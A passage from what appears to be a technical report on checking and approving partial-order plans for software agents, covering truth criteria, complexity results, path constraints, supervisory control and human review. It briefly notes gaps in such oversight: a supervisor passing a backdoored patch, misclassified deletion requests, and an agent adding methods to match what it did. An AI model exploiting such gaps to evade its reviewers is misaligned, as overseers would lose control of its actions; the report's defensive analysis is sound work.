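In the database move, M needs the old database to be online. This requirement passes the check because the database is online at the start and the only step that takes it offline, D, must come after M. If we replace T ≺ D with M ≺ D, as in the looser plan, but keep the rule that D needs a tested copy, the first condition fails because T supplies the tested copy but no longer has to come before D. The reviewer can find this mistake without looking at any of the 24 sequences.

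The database move has nine preconditions, counting the three facts in the goal, so a full check takes nine tests. A plan with 200 steps and three preconditions per step needs about 600 tests. Each test compares at most 40,000 pairs of steps, so the full check takes at most about 24 million simple comparisons. A computer can do these quickly, even though the plan may permit more than 10³⁰⁰ sequences if it has few constraints.

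When a plan also leaves the choice of objects open, whether a step affects a given fact can depend on that choice. Suppose a plan turns on server *x*, shuts down server *y*, and then starts *y* again, and nobody has chosen the servers yet. If *x* and *y* are different servers, the shutdown doesn't affect *x*. If they are the same server, the shutdown turns *x* off and the restart turns it back on. Server *x* is on at the end in both cases.

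Chapman's full criterion covers such cases. He calls a step that could undo the fact a clobberer, and a step that repairs the damage is the white knight mentioned earlier. A fact *p* is necessarily true at point *s* if and only if

∃*t* [□(*t* ≤ *s*) ∧ □asserted(*p*, *t*)] ∧ ∀*c* ∀*q* [□(*s* ≺ *c*) ∨ □¬denies(*c*, *q*) ∨ □(*q* ≉ *p*) ∨ ∃*w* ∃*r* (□(*c* ≺ *w*) ∧ □(*w* ≺ *s*) ∧ □asserts(*w*, *r*) ∧ (*p* ≈ *q* ⇒ *p* ≈ *r*))]

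Here □ means "in every completion", and *p* ≈ *q* means that two descriptions refer to the same fact. The first bracket requires a point *t*, no later than *s*, at which *p* has certainly become true. The second requires every possible clobberer *c* to come after *s*, not undo *q*, undo some fact other than *p*, or be followed by a white knight *w* that restores *p* whenever *c* has undone it. A program can test this in time that grows with the cube of the number of steps.

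### Why the whole plan is easier to check than a part of it

A single test of this kind can give the wrong answer. The first condition requires an earlier step that supplies the fact, but that step has its own preconditions and might not be able to run. Nebel and Bäckström point out that Chapman's proof assumes it can. They prove that this assumption is harmless if every precondition in the plan passes the test.

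Suppose every precondition passes but some linearization still fails. The first step that can't run must be missing a fact it needs, though all the steps before it ran. The last of those steps to change the fact can't have made it false, because a white knight would then have followed and restored it. So the fact was either true from the start or made true by an earlier step, which means the failing step could run, contradicting the assumption.

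A program can decide in polynomial time whether a partial-order plan is valid, as long as no action has conditional effects. Predicting the outcome of a partly ordered set of events is much harder if some of the events may have no effect.

A small network from Nebel and Bäckström's paper, recast here as a parcel service, shows the difficulty. A parcel starts at depot *v*, and six vans each make one trip: *v* to *w*, *v* to *x*, *w* to *x*, *w* to *y*, *x* to *y*, and *y* to *z*. Each van takes the parcel if it is there and leaves without it otherwise. The timetable requires only that the van from *x* to *y* leave before the van from *v* to *x*, and that the van from *w* to *y* leave before the van from *v* to *w*.

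The parcel can reach *z* only through *w*, *x* and *y*, which happens in 2 of the 180 permitted orders. To find such an order, a program has to find a route that never uses both trips of a constrained pair. For networks of any size, this problem is NP-complete, meaning it is among the hardest of the problems whose solutions are quick to check.

No valid plan has this structure, because in a valid plan each step's precondition holds in every order the plan permits. If a van could leave without its parcel in even one of those orders, the plan would be invalid. Validity is easy to check because its definition is this strict.

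It is harder to check the weaker requirement that at least one linearization can run. Nebel and Bäckström proved that this problem is NP-complete, again for plans without conditional effects. In the previous section's terms, this is the angelic question about order, while the demonic question, whether every linearization can run, is easy. A reviewer needs the answer to the demonic question because the reviewer doesn't control the order.

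Kambhampati and Nau (1996), in *On the nature and role of modal truth criteria in planning*, explain why checking that every order a plan permits will work differs from checking that at least one will. A program can check that every order works by testing each precondition separately, since a plan passes if each precondition holds in every order. Separate tests can't show that at least one order works, because each precondition may hold in a different order, and there may be no order in which all of them hold.

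One of their examples has two unordered steps. One moves block *a* from the table onto block *b*, and the other moves it back to the table. Chapman also gave a version of his criterion for possible truth, which implies that *a* may end up on *b* because the stacking step could come last. But the other step would then have to come first, which is impossible because *a* starts on the table. The only order that can be executed leaves *a* on the table, so this version of the criterion is wrong.

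A reviewer might accept a weaker guarantee, that a condition holds in every run that finishes. In the looser database plan, the test comes before the deletion in every such run, because D can't run without a tested copy. Kambhampati and Nau call this partial truth and show that checking it is NP-hard. They add that anyone given a plan with only this guarantee would have to work out which of its many orders can run.

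### Conditional effects and open objects

Suppose the database move has a seventh step, K, which clears temporary files and can run at any time. If K runs after M has copied the data, it also deletes the backup, which the company now wants to keep. The plan permits 84 sequences, and the backup survives only in the 42 where K comes before M.

One conditional step is easy to analyze, but several can interact. Suppose two unordered steps set the same switch, one to "on" and the other to "off", so their order determines the final setting. Ten such pairs, each with its own switch, allow 1,024 combinations of settings, and later steps with conditional effects can make the outcome depend on all ten switches. Proofs that such problems are hard often use this idea. *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning*, for instance, uses each permitted order to assign "true" or "false" to a list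 of variables.

When actions have conditional effects, deciding whether a plan is valid is co-NP-complete. A program can quickly confirm that a given sequence fails, but no known method quickly finds a failing sequence, or rules one out, for every plan.

Researchers usually attributed this difficulty to conditional effects. Kambhampati and Nau show that Chapman's proof depends just as much on the assumption that a conditional step can run in any state, with one set of effects if its preconditions hold and another if they don't. Every order can therefore be executed, so a program can't find the answer by testing preconditions one at a time.

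The check can also be hard when no step has conditional effects, if the plan leaves open which objects its steps use. Chapman's planning language has infinitely many objects. If a step's precondition depends on a free choice among them, some choice always makes it false, so the plan is invalid without further checking. A real agent chooses from a finite list, and Kambhampati and Nau proved that the problem is then co-NP-hard. If three servers are eligible, for example, all three might work, and the reviewer has to find out. A program can do this by repeating the ordinary check for each server, but ten open choices with three options each have 59,049 combinations.

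When actions have uncertain outcomes, different orders of the same plan may have different chances of success. *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning* considers rating a partial-order plan by its worst order, its best order, or the average over all orders. Even in domains with few enough states to list one by one, rating a plan is co-NP-complete by its worst order, NP-complete by its best, and PP-complete by the average. Rating by the average is at least as hard as either of the others, because PP is the class of problems of deciding whether more than half of all possibilities succeed.

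### Building a plan that is easy to check

Unlike Chapman's planner, UCPOP never has to determine whether a fact holds in an arbitrary unfinished plan, because it adds enough links and constraints to make the fact hold. It can therefore handle conditional effects without the difficulty shown by Chapman's result, which he took as a sign that efficient general-purpose planning with richer descriptions of actions was impossible.

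The goal now includes the backup, so the plan has a causal link from B to End, and K threatens that link. UCPOP can order K before B, which leaves 21 sequences. It can also "confront" the threat by giving K a new precondition, that the data have not been copied yet. Protecting this precondition requires ordering K before M, which leaves all 42 sequences that work. In both cases, a program can quickly confirm that no link in the finished plan is under threat. The search is now the difficult part, because each way of removing a threat leads to another plan that UCPOP may have to explore.

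Kambhampati and Nau point out that a planner can overlook many valid partial-order plans, as long as it still finds a plan for every solvable problem. A reviewer who receives a plan from elsewhere has to judge that particular plan, but can ask for the causal links and added preconditions and check those.

When no links are available, Nebel and Bäckström suggest using tests that run quickly and never pass an invalid plan, though they reject some valid ones. One such test looks at every conditional effect that isn't supposed to occur and requires that at least one fact in the effect's condition can never hold when the step starts. The plan that lets K run at any time fails this test because the data may have been copied before K starts, but the plan passes if K ≺ M is added.

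### Valid executions that a reviewer would refuse

A valid plan can permit executions that a reviewer would reject. In 2 of the 12 sequences of the original database move, N comes last, so the users learn of the move only after their old database is gone. Both sequences end in the same state as the other ten, so checking the final state cannot detect the problem.

Some rules about the path are easy to check because they concern a single fact at a single step. "The users must know before the deletion" means that "users notified" must be necessarily true just before D. N supplies that fact but doesn't have to come before D, so the first condition of the criterion fails. The reviewer can also simply look at whether the constraints imply N ≺ D. If they don't, the plan permits at least one sequence with the deletion first. (Adding N ≺ D would remove both bad sequences, and the next section covers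 this kind of repair.)

A rule can also offer alternatives. Suppose the agent sends both an email and an intranet notice, and at least one of them must go out before the deletion. A sequence breaks this rule only if the deletion comes before both. The reviewer can add those two orderings to a copy of the plan and check whether the constraints form a loop. If they don't, the plan permits a sequence that breaks the rule.

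Rules about combinations of facts can be much harder to check. Nebel and Bäckström state, leaving the proof to the reader, that it is NP-hard to decide whether a given set of facts could all be true at once just before a given step. This holds even for valid plans without conditional effects, where each fact alone would be easy to check.

### Counting states instead of sequences

Other rules apply throughout the execution, such as "the old database must never be gone while the users are uninformed". To check such a rule, a program has to examine every state the agent can pass through, but there are often far fewer states than sequences.

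Ten steps without ordering constraints can run in 10! = 3,628,800 orders, but there are only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets of completed steps. If the state depends only on which steps are complete, a program can examine one state per set instead of every order, as it can when counting linearizations.

The twelve sequences of the database move pass through 84 states in total, counting the first and last state of each, but only 14 of these are distinct. The rule fails in one of the 14, the state in which the agent has done everything except notify the users. Both bad sequences pass through that state.

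If all unordered steps commute, the state depends only on which steps have been completed. Two steps commute if neither can prevent the other from running and both orders lead to the same state. For ordinary actions, it is enough that neither step changes a variable the other needs and that they don't set the same variable to different values. In the database move, all six pairs of unordered steps commute.

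Commuting steps offer another way to validate a plan. A person can turn one permitted sequence into any other by repeatedly swapping neighbouring steps that the plan leaves unordered. If all unordered pairs commute, none of these swaps makes a step fail or changes the final state. A reviewer of the database move can therefore check one sequence and the six unordered pairs, and if these pass, the other eleven sequences must work too.

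A plan that fails this test may still be valid. In the tool-cabinet plan, taking out the saw and returning the drill don't commute, because their order determines whether the cabinet is locked afterwards. All six sequences still reach the goal.

### Letting one sequence represent many

Programs that verify software and hardware face the same problem when several processes run at once. In model checking, a program examines all the states that such a system can reach, and it can use commuting steps to skip many of them. This technique, partial-order reduction, follows only some of the possible next steps from each state. One version chooses those steps according to four conditions:

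1. If any step can run, the program must follow at least one.
2. A step that doesn't commute with one of the chosen steps can't run before one of the chosen steps has run.
3. If the program skips any step that could run, none of the chosen steps may change a fact that the rule mentions.
4. The program can't go round a loop of states forever while skipping the same step.

The first two conditions are enough to find every state in which the system can stop, which for a plan includes every possible final state and every point where the agent could get stuck. With all four conditions, the reduction also preserves rules about the path that use words like "always", "never" and "until", as long as they don't specify what happens immediately next. A plan with a fixed set of steps always satisfies the fourth condition, because no step runs twice.

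Take the rule that the old database must never be gone while the users are uninformed. B, C, M and T don't affect either fact, so the program can follow those four steps in that order and postpone N. Then only D and N remain. Both change a fact in the rule, so the program has to try both orders. It examines two sequences:

- B, C, M, T, D, N
- B, C, M, T, N, D

Only the first of these two sequences breaks the rule. Together they represent all twelve sequences, so checking them is enough to show that the plan permits a violation. It doesn't show how common violations are, because one of the two sequences breaks the rule but only two of the original twelve do.

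Whether the program can check one sequence in place of another depends on the rule. If only the final state matters, checking a single sequence is enough. But a program that checks only one might pick the second, in which the notice goes out in time, and never examine the order that the reviewer would refuse.

The two sequences also aren't enough to check which steps can come immediately after others. In both, the agent creates the new database between the backup and the copying, but in 5 of the 12 sequences it starts copying directly after the backup. The order of B and C therefore matters to a company that cares about the age of the backup, even though the two steps commute.

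Some rules allow large savings. If ten steps are independent and the rule doesn't mention their effects, checking one sequence of 11 states covers all 3,628,800 orders.

### Comparing a log with the plan

Suppose the agent has finished the database move and logged the steps in the order N, B, C, M, T, D. A program can check whether the plan permitted this execution by confirming that each step appears exactly once and nothing else appears, then comparing the positions of the two steps in each ordering constraint. It needs to check only the four written constraints, because any sequence that satisfies them also satisfies the implied ones.

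If the run stopped early, the program checks that every step in the log came after all the steps that must precede it. The recovery described earlier (N, B, C, M, T, D, N) fails because N appears twice, although it was a sensible response to a failed notice.

Open objects cause no difficulty here because the log shows which servers the agent used, so a program can test a constraint such as "E ≺ C or *x* ≠ *z*" directly. Conditional effects cause no difficulty either, because the constraints concern the order of the steps regardless of their effects.

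However, this check only compares the log with the plan. If the agent notified the users after the deletion, the run still passes, because the approved plan permits that order.

The check gets harder when a plan contains the same action more than once. Suppose a maintenance plan restarts a server twice and installs an update. One restart, R1, must come before the update, and the other, R2, can come at any time. The log shows "restart, install update, restart". The agent followed the plan if the first restart was R1, but installed the update too early if it was R2. The plan permits this sequence because one of the two ways to match the restarts to the log satisfies the ordering rule, but the program has to find that match. With ten identical steps, there are 3,628,800 ways to match them to the entries in the log.

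A partial order in which actions can repeat is called a partially ordered multiset, or pomset, and its language is the set of action sequences it permits. Feigenbaum, Kahn and Lund proved in 1993 that deciding whether a given sequence belongs to the language of a given pomset is NP-complete. Checking one execution log against such a plan can therefore be harder than validating the whole plan.

There are two simple ways to avoid this. The plan can fix the order of all identical steps, so that the first restart in the log must be the first restart in the plan. Or the agent can log the name of each step along with its action. Kambhampati and Nau's definition of a plan gives every step a unique name, because two steps with the same preconditions and effects would otherwise be indistinguishable.

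### Checking plans that name tasks

When a plan names tasks, a program also has to consider how the agent might refine them. Some hierarchical planners adapted Chapman's criterion. According to *An Overview of Hierarchical Task Network Planning* (2014), UMCP extended it to cover compound tasks and evaluated it in quadratic time. SIPE-2 limited which orderings a plan could leave open, because its own test would otherwise have been NP-complete. In NONLIN and its successor O-Plan2, the test of whether a fact holds could also return "maybe", with a list of ways to make the fact certain.

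These planners test one unfinished plan at a time, but a reviewer has to consider every refinement, and for some rules no algorithm can always do this. For example, a reviewer may want to know that no completed run of a plan will erase the audit log. If we add erasing the log as the last step of any hierarchical plan, the new plan satisfies this rule exactly when the original plan has no run that finishes. An algorithm that could always check the rule could therefore always determine whether a hierarchical plan has a run that finishes, which Erol and colleagues proved no algorithm can do.

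If no task can contain itself, the number of refinements is finite and a program can in principle try them all. But twenty tasks with two methods each have 1,048,576 combinations of methods. The cautious test from the previous section avoids trying them one by one by using what each task always does and what it sometimes does.

To check a log against a hierarchical task network (HTN) plan, a program has to find a series of refinements that produces exactly the logged actions. *On the Complexity of HTN Plan Verification and Its Implications for Plan Recognition* (Behnke, Höller and Biundo, 2015) proves that this is NP-complete even when the actions are already known to be able to run in the logged order, which is nearly all that has to be checked for a classical plan.

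The task is easy in the database move. If the log is B, C, M1, N1, M2, T, D, M1 and M2 can only come from the file method, and N1 can only be the email. But if an agent moved ten databases at once and the log contained only ten exports and ten loads, the program would have to work out which export belongs to which load, and each match might conflict with another constraint.

The problem becomes much easier if the order of tasks is fixed in every network. The actions that come from one task are then next to each other in the log, like the words of a phrase in a sentence, so a program can use a standard parsing method. Starting with single actions, it records which tasks could have produced each stretch of the log. A method with two subtasks fits a stretch if the first subtask could have produced the beginning and the second the rest. The program can break longer methods into two-subtask methods.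 A log of 200 actions has 20,100 stretches and about 1.3 million ways to divide them in two, so the work is manageable.

For plans that allow interleaving, Höller and colleagues (2022) turn the check into a new planning problem that has a solution only if the original plan permits the logged sequence. An existing hierarchical planner can then solve this new problem.

An agent can make this search unnecessary by recording which method it used for each task and which actions resulted. The program then only has to confirm each refinement. It must use the methods as they stood at approval. Otherwise, an agent that can add methods could add one that fits whatever it did.

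The table below shows how hard each check is for different kinds of plan. Unless noted otherwise, the middle column is about validity, and the log records which step each action belongs to.

| Plan | Before approval: does every permitted execution work? | Afterwards: did the plan permit this execution? |
|---|---|---|
| Total order | One pass through the sequence | Compare the two sequences |
| Partial order, ordinary actions | Polynomial time | One comparison per written constraint |
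| Partial order, log doesn't distinguish identical steps | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Partial order with conditional effects | co-NP-complete | One comparison per written constraint |
| Objects left open, finite list of choices | co-NP-hard | Quick, because the log names the objects |
| Tasks, order fixed in every network | Decidable for rules about completed runs | Polynomial time, by parsing |
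| Tasks whose steps can interleave | Undecidable for some rules if tasks can contain themselves | NP-complete |

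## How can a reviewer state which variations are allowed?

A reviewer who accepts ten of the twelve sequences of the database move needs a way to record which ten. The notation matters because a program may change the plan after approval, and the agent may meet a situation that nobody described.

### Adding an ordering

A reviewer's simplest option is to add an ordering constraint. Adding N ≺ D, so that the notice goes out before the deletion, removes exactly the two sequences in which N comes last. This fixes the order of one more pair of steps, so flex falls from 0.40 to 0.33.

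The action model does not require the ordering N ≺ D, so a program that removes unneeded orderings would delete it and permit all twelve sequences again.

To prevent this, the reviewer can make "users notified" a precondition of D, which gives N ≺ D a PC reason. The ordering then remains as long as N is the only step that notifies the users.

The precondition also covers the case where the notice fails to arrive, which the ordering alone does not. Suppose N runs and the mail system then reports that nobody received the notice. An agent that follows only N ≺ D may still delete the old database, because N came before D. With the precondition, it has to wait until a notice gets through. The drawback is that a precondition belongs to the action, so it applies to every plan that deletes a database, including databases that nobody uses.

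### Rules about the whole run

PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, is the standard notation for giving problems to planners. Gerevini and Long (2006), in *Preferences and Soft Constraints in PDDL3*, extended it with constraints on the whole series of states that a plan passes through. These constraints can apply to one problem or to a whole domain. Gerevini and Long suggest applying them to the domain for legal constraints and operating procedures, which must hold in every plan even though they are not physical limits.

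| Operator | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| always *p* | *p* holds in every state | The old database is online or a backup exists |
| at-most-once *p* | *p* holds during at most one unbroken stretch | Once offline, the old database stays offline |
| sometime-before *p* *q* | If *p* holds in a state, *q* held in an earlier one | The users knew before the old database was gone |
| always-within *t* *p* *q* | Whenever *p* holds, *q* holds within time *t* | The data are copied within 150 minutes of the backup |

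The last example limits the age of the backup. Copying takes two hours, so it has to start within half an hour of the backup, whether the agent creates the new database before or after the backup.

In PDDL3, the notification rule is:

`(sometime-before (old-database-gone) (users-notified))`

The second fact written in the rule is the one that must come first. A reviewer who swaps the two facts gets the opposite rule, which permits only the two sequences they wanted to remove.

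A similar rule uses "always" to say that the old database is never gone while the users are uninformed. The two rules agree on all twelve sequences but differ in other cases. *Two Constraint Compilation Methods for Lifted Planning* (2025) explains that "sometime-before" requires a strictly earlier state. If the notice and the deletion took effect at the same moment, they would therefore satisfy the "always" rule but not the "sometime-before" rule. If a delivery failure was discovered after the deletion, it would break only the "always" rule.

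Unlike an ordering, a path rule can also allow alternatives. The earlier rule, for example, requires either the email or the intranet notice to go out before the deletion. A plan with both notices permits 84 sequences, and the rule excludes the four in which both come last. To exclude those four with an ordering, the reviewer would have to put the email before the deletion, or the intranet notice before it. Either choice leaves only 70 sequences and so removes ten that the reviewer would accept.

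*LexiCon* (2025) is a benchmark that gives language models constraints like these in ordinary language and verifies their plans with a program.

PDDL3 constraints describe states, not actions, so they can give the wrong result when a reviewer wants to limit how often the agent does something. The constraint "at most once: users notified" allows a second, needless notice, because the fact stays true. But if the first notice fails and the agent sends a useful second one, the fact becomes true, then false, then true again, which breaks the constraint. Gerevini and Long acknowledge that being able to refer to actions would be valuable too.

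Rule-based process languages, developed for business workflows, do refer to actions. One of them is Declare, which *Conformance Checking Based on Multi-Perspective Declarative Process Models* (2015) credits to Pesic and van der Aalst. An author builds a model from ready-made templates, each of which stands for a formula in temporal logic. The notification rule is Precedence(N, D), and *Direct Encoding of Declare Constraints in ASP* (2024) gives the formula for that template:

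¬D W N

W is the "weak until" operator. The formula means that D doesn't happen until N has happened, and it also holds if D never happens.

Precedence lets one notice cover any number of deletions. Likewise, Precedence(T, D) lets the agent test once and delete repeatedly. A stronger template, alternate precedence, requires a new test before each deletion. The table in *Time to Reason* (2026) also includes response (if one action occurs, another must eventually follow) and not co-existence (two actions can't both occur in the same run).

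### Actions that nobody foresaw

A plan lists the actions an agent may take, whereas a set of rules lists the forbidden ones. *Conformance Checking Based on Multi-Perspective Declarative Process Models* calls plan-like models "closed", because anything they don't specify is forbidden, and calls rule-based Declare models "open".

A closed model and a set of declarative rules can describe the same executions. *From Sound Workflow Nets to LTLf Declarative Specifications by Casting Three Spells* (2025) translates one kind of closed model into Declare-style rules. For the database move, five precedence rules and the requirement that each step occur exactly once permit the same ten sequences as the plan with N ≺ D, as long as no other actions exist.

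Suppose the agent thinks of a seventh action. The plan permits no execution that contains this action, but the rules don't mention it, so the agent can take it at any point. That makes 70 executions if the agent takes it once, and infinitely many if the agent can repeat it.

Whether that is good depends on the action. If the disk fills up during the copy, the agent might compress some old log files, and few reviewers would object. It might also open the new database to the public internet to speed up the copy. The rules permit both actions, while the plan forbids both, so under the plan the agent has to stop and ask even about the log files.

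According to *Exploring Business Process Deviance with Sequential and Declarative Patterns* (2021), declarative models suit loosely structured work because they shift decisions from the workflow system to the user. An employee knows many rules that nobody wrote into the model, such as not publishing customer data. A reviewer who approves such a model for a software agent assumes that the agent also knows and follows those rules.

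Rules about facts cover unforeseen actions better than rules about named actions do. "Always: customer data are private" forbids opening the database to the internet even if nobody foresaw that action. However, a program can apply the rule only if its action model shows that the action would make the data public, and the model has no entry for an action nobody thought of. A reasonable compromise is to let the agent take unlisted actions that only read data and to require a new approval for other unlisted actions.

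### The largest set of safe choices

Ordering constraints and path rules specify what must happen, but the agent doesn't control everything that happens. Ramadge and Wonham (1989), in *The Control of Discrete Event Systems*, divide events into controllable ones, which a supervisor can block, and uncontrollable ones, which it can't, such as a machine breaking down. The supervisor observes the events so far and decides which controllable events to allow next, but it can't force any event to happen.

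A program can compute the maximally permissive supervisor, which is the one that blocks as little as possible. The program starts with all possible behaviour and removes the forbidden states. It then removes every state from which an uncontrollable event leads to a removed state, and repeats this until nothing changes. If the agent must also be able to finish, the program removes the states from which the agent can't finish, then checks the uncontrollable events again.

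In the database move, once the copy has passed its test, the agent only has to notify the users and delete the old database. Suppose it deletes the database by queueing a job, which the server starts some time during the night and finishes later. The agent controls neither when the job starts nor when it finishes. The reviewer's rule is that the old database must never be gone while the users are uninformed.

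| Deletion job | Users uninformed | Users notified |
|---|---|---|
| Not queued | Stays | Stays |
| Queued | Removed in round 2 | Stays |
| Running | Removed in round 1 | Stays |
| Finished | Forbidden | Stays |

In round 1, the program removes the state in which the job is running and the users are uninformed, because the job could finish before the notice goes out. In round 2, it removes the state in which the job is queued and the users are uninformed, because the job could start. Round 3 removes nothing, since only the agent can queue the job. The supervisor therefore blocks only queueing the job before notifying the users. If an agent queued the job and sent the notice a minute later, the notice would still go out before the job finished on most nights.

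Now suppose the mail system can report a failed delivery at any time until the job starts. Having the job queued is unsafe even after the users are notified, because the failure report may arrive just before the job starts. Round 3 therefore removes that state as well. The agent can never queue the job, so no supervisor can both enforce the rule and let the agent finish.

A confirmation step solves the problem. If the server waits for the agent to confirm the job before starting it, the supervisor can block the confirmation until the users have been informed. The agent can then finish, and may even queue the job before sending the notice.

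Gu and Zhu (2026), in *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI*, reached a similar result for an AI agent that releases software. An incident can freeze releases at any time, even after a rollout has started. They found that safe deployment requires a step that the supervisor can refuse after the rollout starts, and they provided one by splitting the rollout into two phases.

Ramadge and Wonham state the general condition in terms of event sequences. Let *L* be the set of sequences that can occur, *K* the set that the reviewer accepts, pre(*K*) the set of beginnings of sequences in *K*, and Σᵤ the set of uncontrollable events. *K* is controllable if

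pre(*K*)Σᵤ ∩ *L* ⊆ pre(*K*)

This means that no uncontrollable event can take a run outside what the reviewer accepts. The union of two controllable subsets of *K* is also controllable, so there is always a largest controllable subset, though it may be empty. *A Process Algebra for Supervisory Coordination* (2011) notes that a unique maximally permissive supervisor may not exist for nondeterministic systems, in which the same event can lead to different states.

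Their own example is a cat and a mouse in a maze of five rooms. Each door is one-way and serves only one of the animals, and the supervisor can close every door but one. The animals must never be in the same room, and both must always be able to return to where they started. The computation starts with 25 combinations of positions and produces a simple policy in which either animal may leave its room, but the other must then stay put until it returns.

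If *m* states describe the possible behaviour and *n* the accepted behaviour, the computation takes at most *mn* rounds. The difficulty is that the number of states grows exponentially with the number of components in the system.

The largest safe set is the best possible result for the executor, but it is only as good for the reviewer as the rules are, because the supervisor permits every variation they don't exclude. Gu and Zhu's supervisor controls which actions occur, in what order and how often, but it doesn't check their content, so it would permit an approved type of action even if the action contained a patch with a hidden backdoor. Its guarantee also fails if the software misclassifies a request to delete the production database as a request to delete a test copy.

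The supervisor that blocks least can also slow an agent down more than a stricter one. In Gu and Zhu's example, an agent can reach its goal directly or through a side room, where it may request a forbidden action. Each time the supervisor refuses a request, the agent tries again, which takes another call to the language model. If the agent tries to enter the side room half the time and, once inside, requests the forbidden action 90 percent of the time, their formulas give an average of six calls under the least restrictive supervisor and two under one that keeps the agent out of the room.

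The same reasoning can justify ordering two steps that could safely run in either order. Gu and Zhu's release agent has to run tests and a security scan. In their illustration, the agent may ask to deploy too early, but only after the tests. If the probability of that request is above 43/60 (about 72 percent), putting the scan first saves calls. A reviewer who saw this ordering without the reason for it might well think it was accidental.

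### Putting a price on each choice removed

For some requirements, no largest safe set exists. Suppose the agent must eventually notify the users but may check the mail server first. A limit of ten checks is safe, and so is a limit of eleven, which permits more executions. Any limit can be raised in this way, but removing it would let the agent keep checking forever and never notify the users.

Bouyer, Markey and colleagues (2011), in *Measuring Permissiveness in Parity Games*, avoid this problem by assigning a penalty to each choice that a strategy blocks. They look for a multi-strategy, which can allow several actions at each point, that meets the requirement with the lowest average penalty per step. *Multi-weighted Reachability Games and Their Application to Permissiveness* (2023) instead adds up the penalties along each run and judges a strategy by the run with the highest total.

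*Permissive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems* (Dräger, Forejt and colleagues, 2015) applies the idea where outcomes are uncertain. In its example, a robot must reach a target in at most five moves on average, while another robot sometimes gets in its way. The best single route takes 3.5 moves on average, and a route that starts in the other direction takes 5. Both meet the limit, so the multi-strategy allows either first move. A multi-strategy is sound only if every way of following it meets the requirement, which is the standard a reviewer needs. Finding the most permissive sound multi-strategy is NP-hard, but the paper's method finds better ones as it runs, so a user can stop it early.

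A reviewer can use penalties to specify that some freedoms matter more than others, which flex and the number of sequences don't show. In the example with two notices, suppose the executor can only follow orderings. Requiring the email before the deletion leaves 70 sequences, and so does requiring the intranet notice before the deletion. If the mail server is often slow, the reviewer might set a penalty of 3 for fixing the email's position and 1 for fixing the intranet notice's position. The program would then fix the intranet notice's position and leave the email's free.

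PDDL3 also has penalties, but they apply to broken rules instead of removed choices. An author can mark a constraint as a preference and give it a weight, and the planner looks for a plan with a low total penalty. A plan that breaks a preference is still valid, so a reviewer who writes the notification rule as a preference allows the two unwanted sequences, though the planner penalizes them.

### Approval in stages

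A reviewer can approve a plan in stages, first the tasks it names and later the method the agent proposes for each. With two methods for copying and two for notifying, the database plan permits 52 executions once N ≺ D is added, but a reviewer who works in stages reads only the outline, one copying method and one notification method.

A reviewer who gives approval later can also use more information, such as the result of the test. If a language model writes methods during the run, approving each one as it appears may be the only way to review it.

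For this to work, each approval must cover only what the reviewer saw. Gu and Zhu let the agent use each approval for only one execution. They can also tie the approval to a digest, a short code computed from the approved item, so that the agent can't use it for a different item. A reviewer could tie the approval of a copying method to the method's exact steps in the same way.

One objection is that early approvals can limit the reviewer's later choices. Suppose the reviewer approved the original outline, without N ≺ D, and the agent has already deleted the old database when it proposes an intranet notice. The reviewer would prefer an email, but the addresses were in the old database. They can still reject the notice, but then nobody notifies the users.

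This problem is less serious if the reviewer approves every stage before the agent starts, because rejecting a method then wastes only planning time. Planning time can also be lost when an approved outline turns out to have no workable refinement. The reviewer must also approve the later stages without knowing how the early steps went.

The other objection to staged approval is delay. In the timetable for the database move, the backup, copying, test and deletion share two hours of slack. If the agent has to wait 45 minutes for approval before each of the last three steps, it loses two and a quarter hours and misses the 06:00 deadline. If it asks about the copying method while the backup is running, that wait adds no delay, and the other two fit within the slack. Staged approval therefore causes the least delay when the agent can propose a method well before it needs to use it.

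A reviewer can also leave open only the choices the agent can undo. In the database move, the agent can discard the backup and the new database and start again, but it can't unsend the notice, and the table of actions includes no way to restore the old database. The agent could therefore back up, create, copy and test without further approval, then stop and ask before notifying or deleting.

This gives the reviewer a test result before the irreversible part, but the pause also restricts the order of the steps. The notice can no longer go out during the copying, so only two of the ten sequences remain.

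Ramadge and Wonham's method can enforce such a policy, since their example requires that the cat and mouse can always return to where they started. The reviewer adds to the action model the steps that discard the backup and the new database, and requires that the agent can always return to the state at approval. The supervisor then blocks the notice and the deletion, because no step undoes them.

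The result depends on what counts as undoing in the model. If someone adds a step that restores the old database from the backup, deletion counts as reversible too, and the supervisor lets the agent delete without asking. Restoring the backup makes "old database online" true again in the model, but the company has still lost everything its users entered after the backup.

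## How well do people review plans that leave choices open?

A program can find a missing ordering almost instantly, but many people who approve plans check them only by reading. The closest evidence on how well people read plans that leave choices open comes from business process modelling, where researchers have compared diagrams of steps with rule-based languages such as Declare. More recent user studies cover the plans and action logs of language-model agents.

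### Diagrams of steps and sets of rules

In *Imperative versus Declarative Process Modeling Languages* (2012), Pichler, Weber and colleagues analysed the answers of 27 students from Berlin and Innsbruck. Each student read four process models, two drawn as flowcharts and two written as sets of rules in ConDec, the earlier name for Declare. Every flowchart had a rule-based counterpart that permitted the same executions. The activities were named with random letters, so students couldn't use what they knew about the business.

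For each model, the students answered four questions about immediate order and four about the conditions for some outcome. In the database move, a question about order might be whether deletion can come directly after copying, and a question about conditions might be what must happen before the agent can delete anything. The experiment tested the prediction that flowcharts suit questions about order and rules suit questions about conditions. Fahland, Luebke and colleagues had made this prediction in *Declarative versus Imperative Process Modeling Languages*, based on a theory from research on computer programs.

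| Questions | Flowchart: correct out of 4 | Rules: correct out of 4 | Flowchart: minutes | Rules: minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate order | 3.26 | 2.61 | 1.91 | 2.21 |
| Conditions | 2.87 | 2.44 | 2.06 | 2.79 |
| Both kinds | 3.06 | 2.53 | 1.98 | 2.50 |

Students got about 24 percent of the questions wrong with flowcharts and 37 percent with rules, and they took longer with rules. They did better with flowcharts even on questions about conditions, which are the questions reviewers mostly ask.

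The students knew flowcharts much better than rules, and Pichler and colleagues found signs that the students were still learning to read rules during the experiment. The researchers therefore asked for a repeat with readers equally trained in both.

For a reviewer, the experiment's design matters more than the students' training. Each flowchart permitted the same executions as its rule-based twin, so the experiment varied the notation but not how much the plan left open. The flowcharts also allowed more than one sequence, because they included parallel branches, choices and loops. The result is a reason to draw an open plan as a diagram instead of writing it as rules, but it doesn't show whether people review a plan less well when it leaves more open.

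### Where readers of rules go wrong

Haisjackl, Barba and colleagues (2014), in *Understanding Declare models*, asked people to think aloud while they read rule-based models of real processes. The first study had nine participants, and the second analysed data from sixteen. All were academics who had worked with process models for years, though most knew Declare only moderately well.

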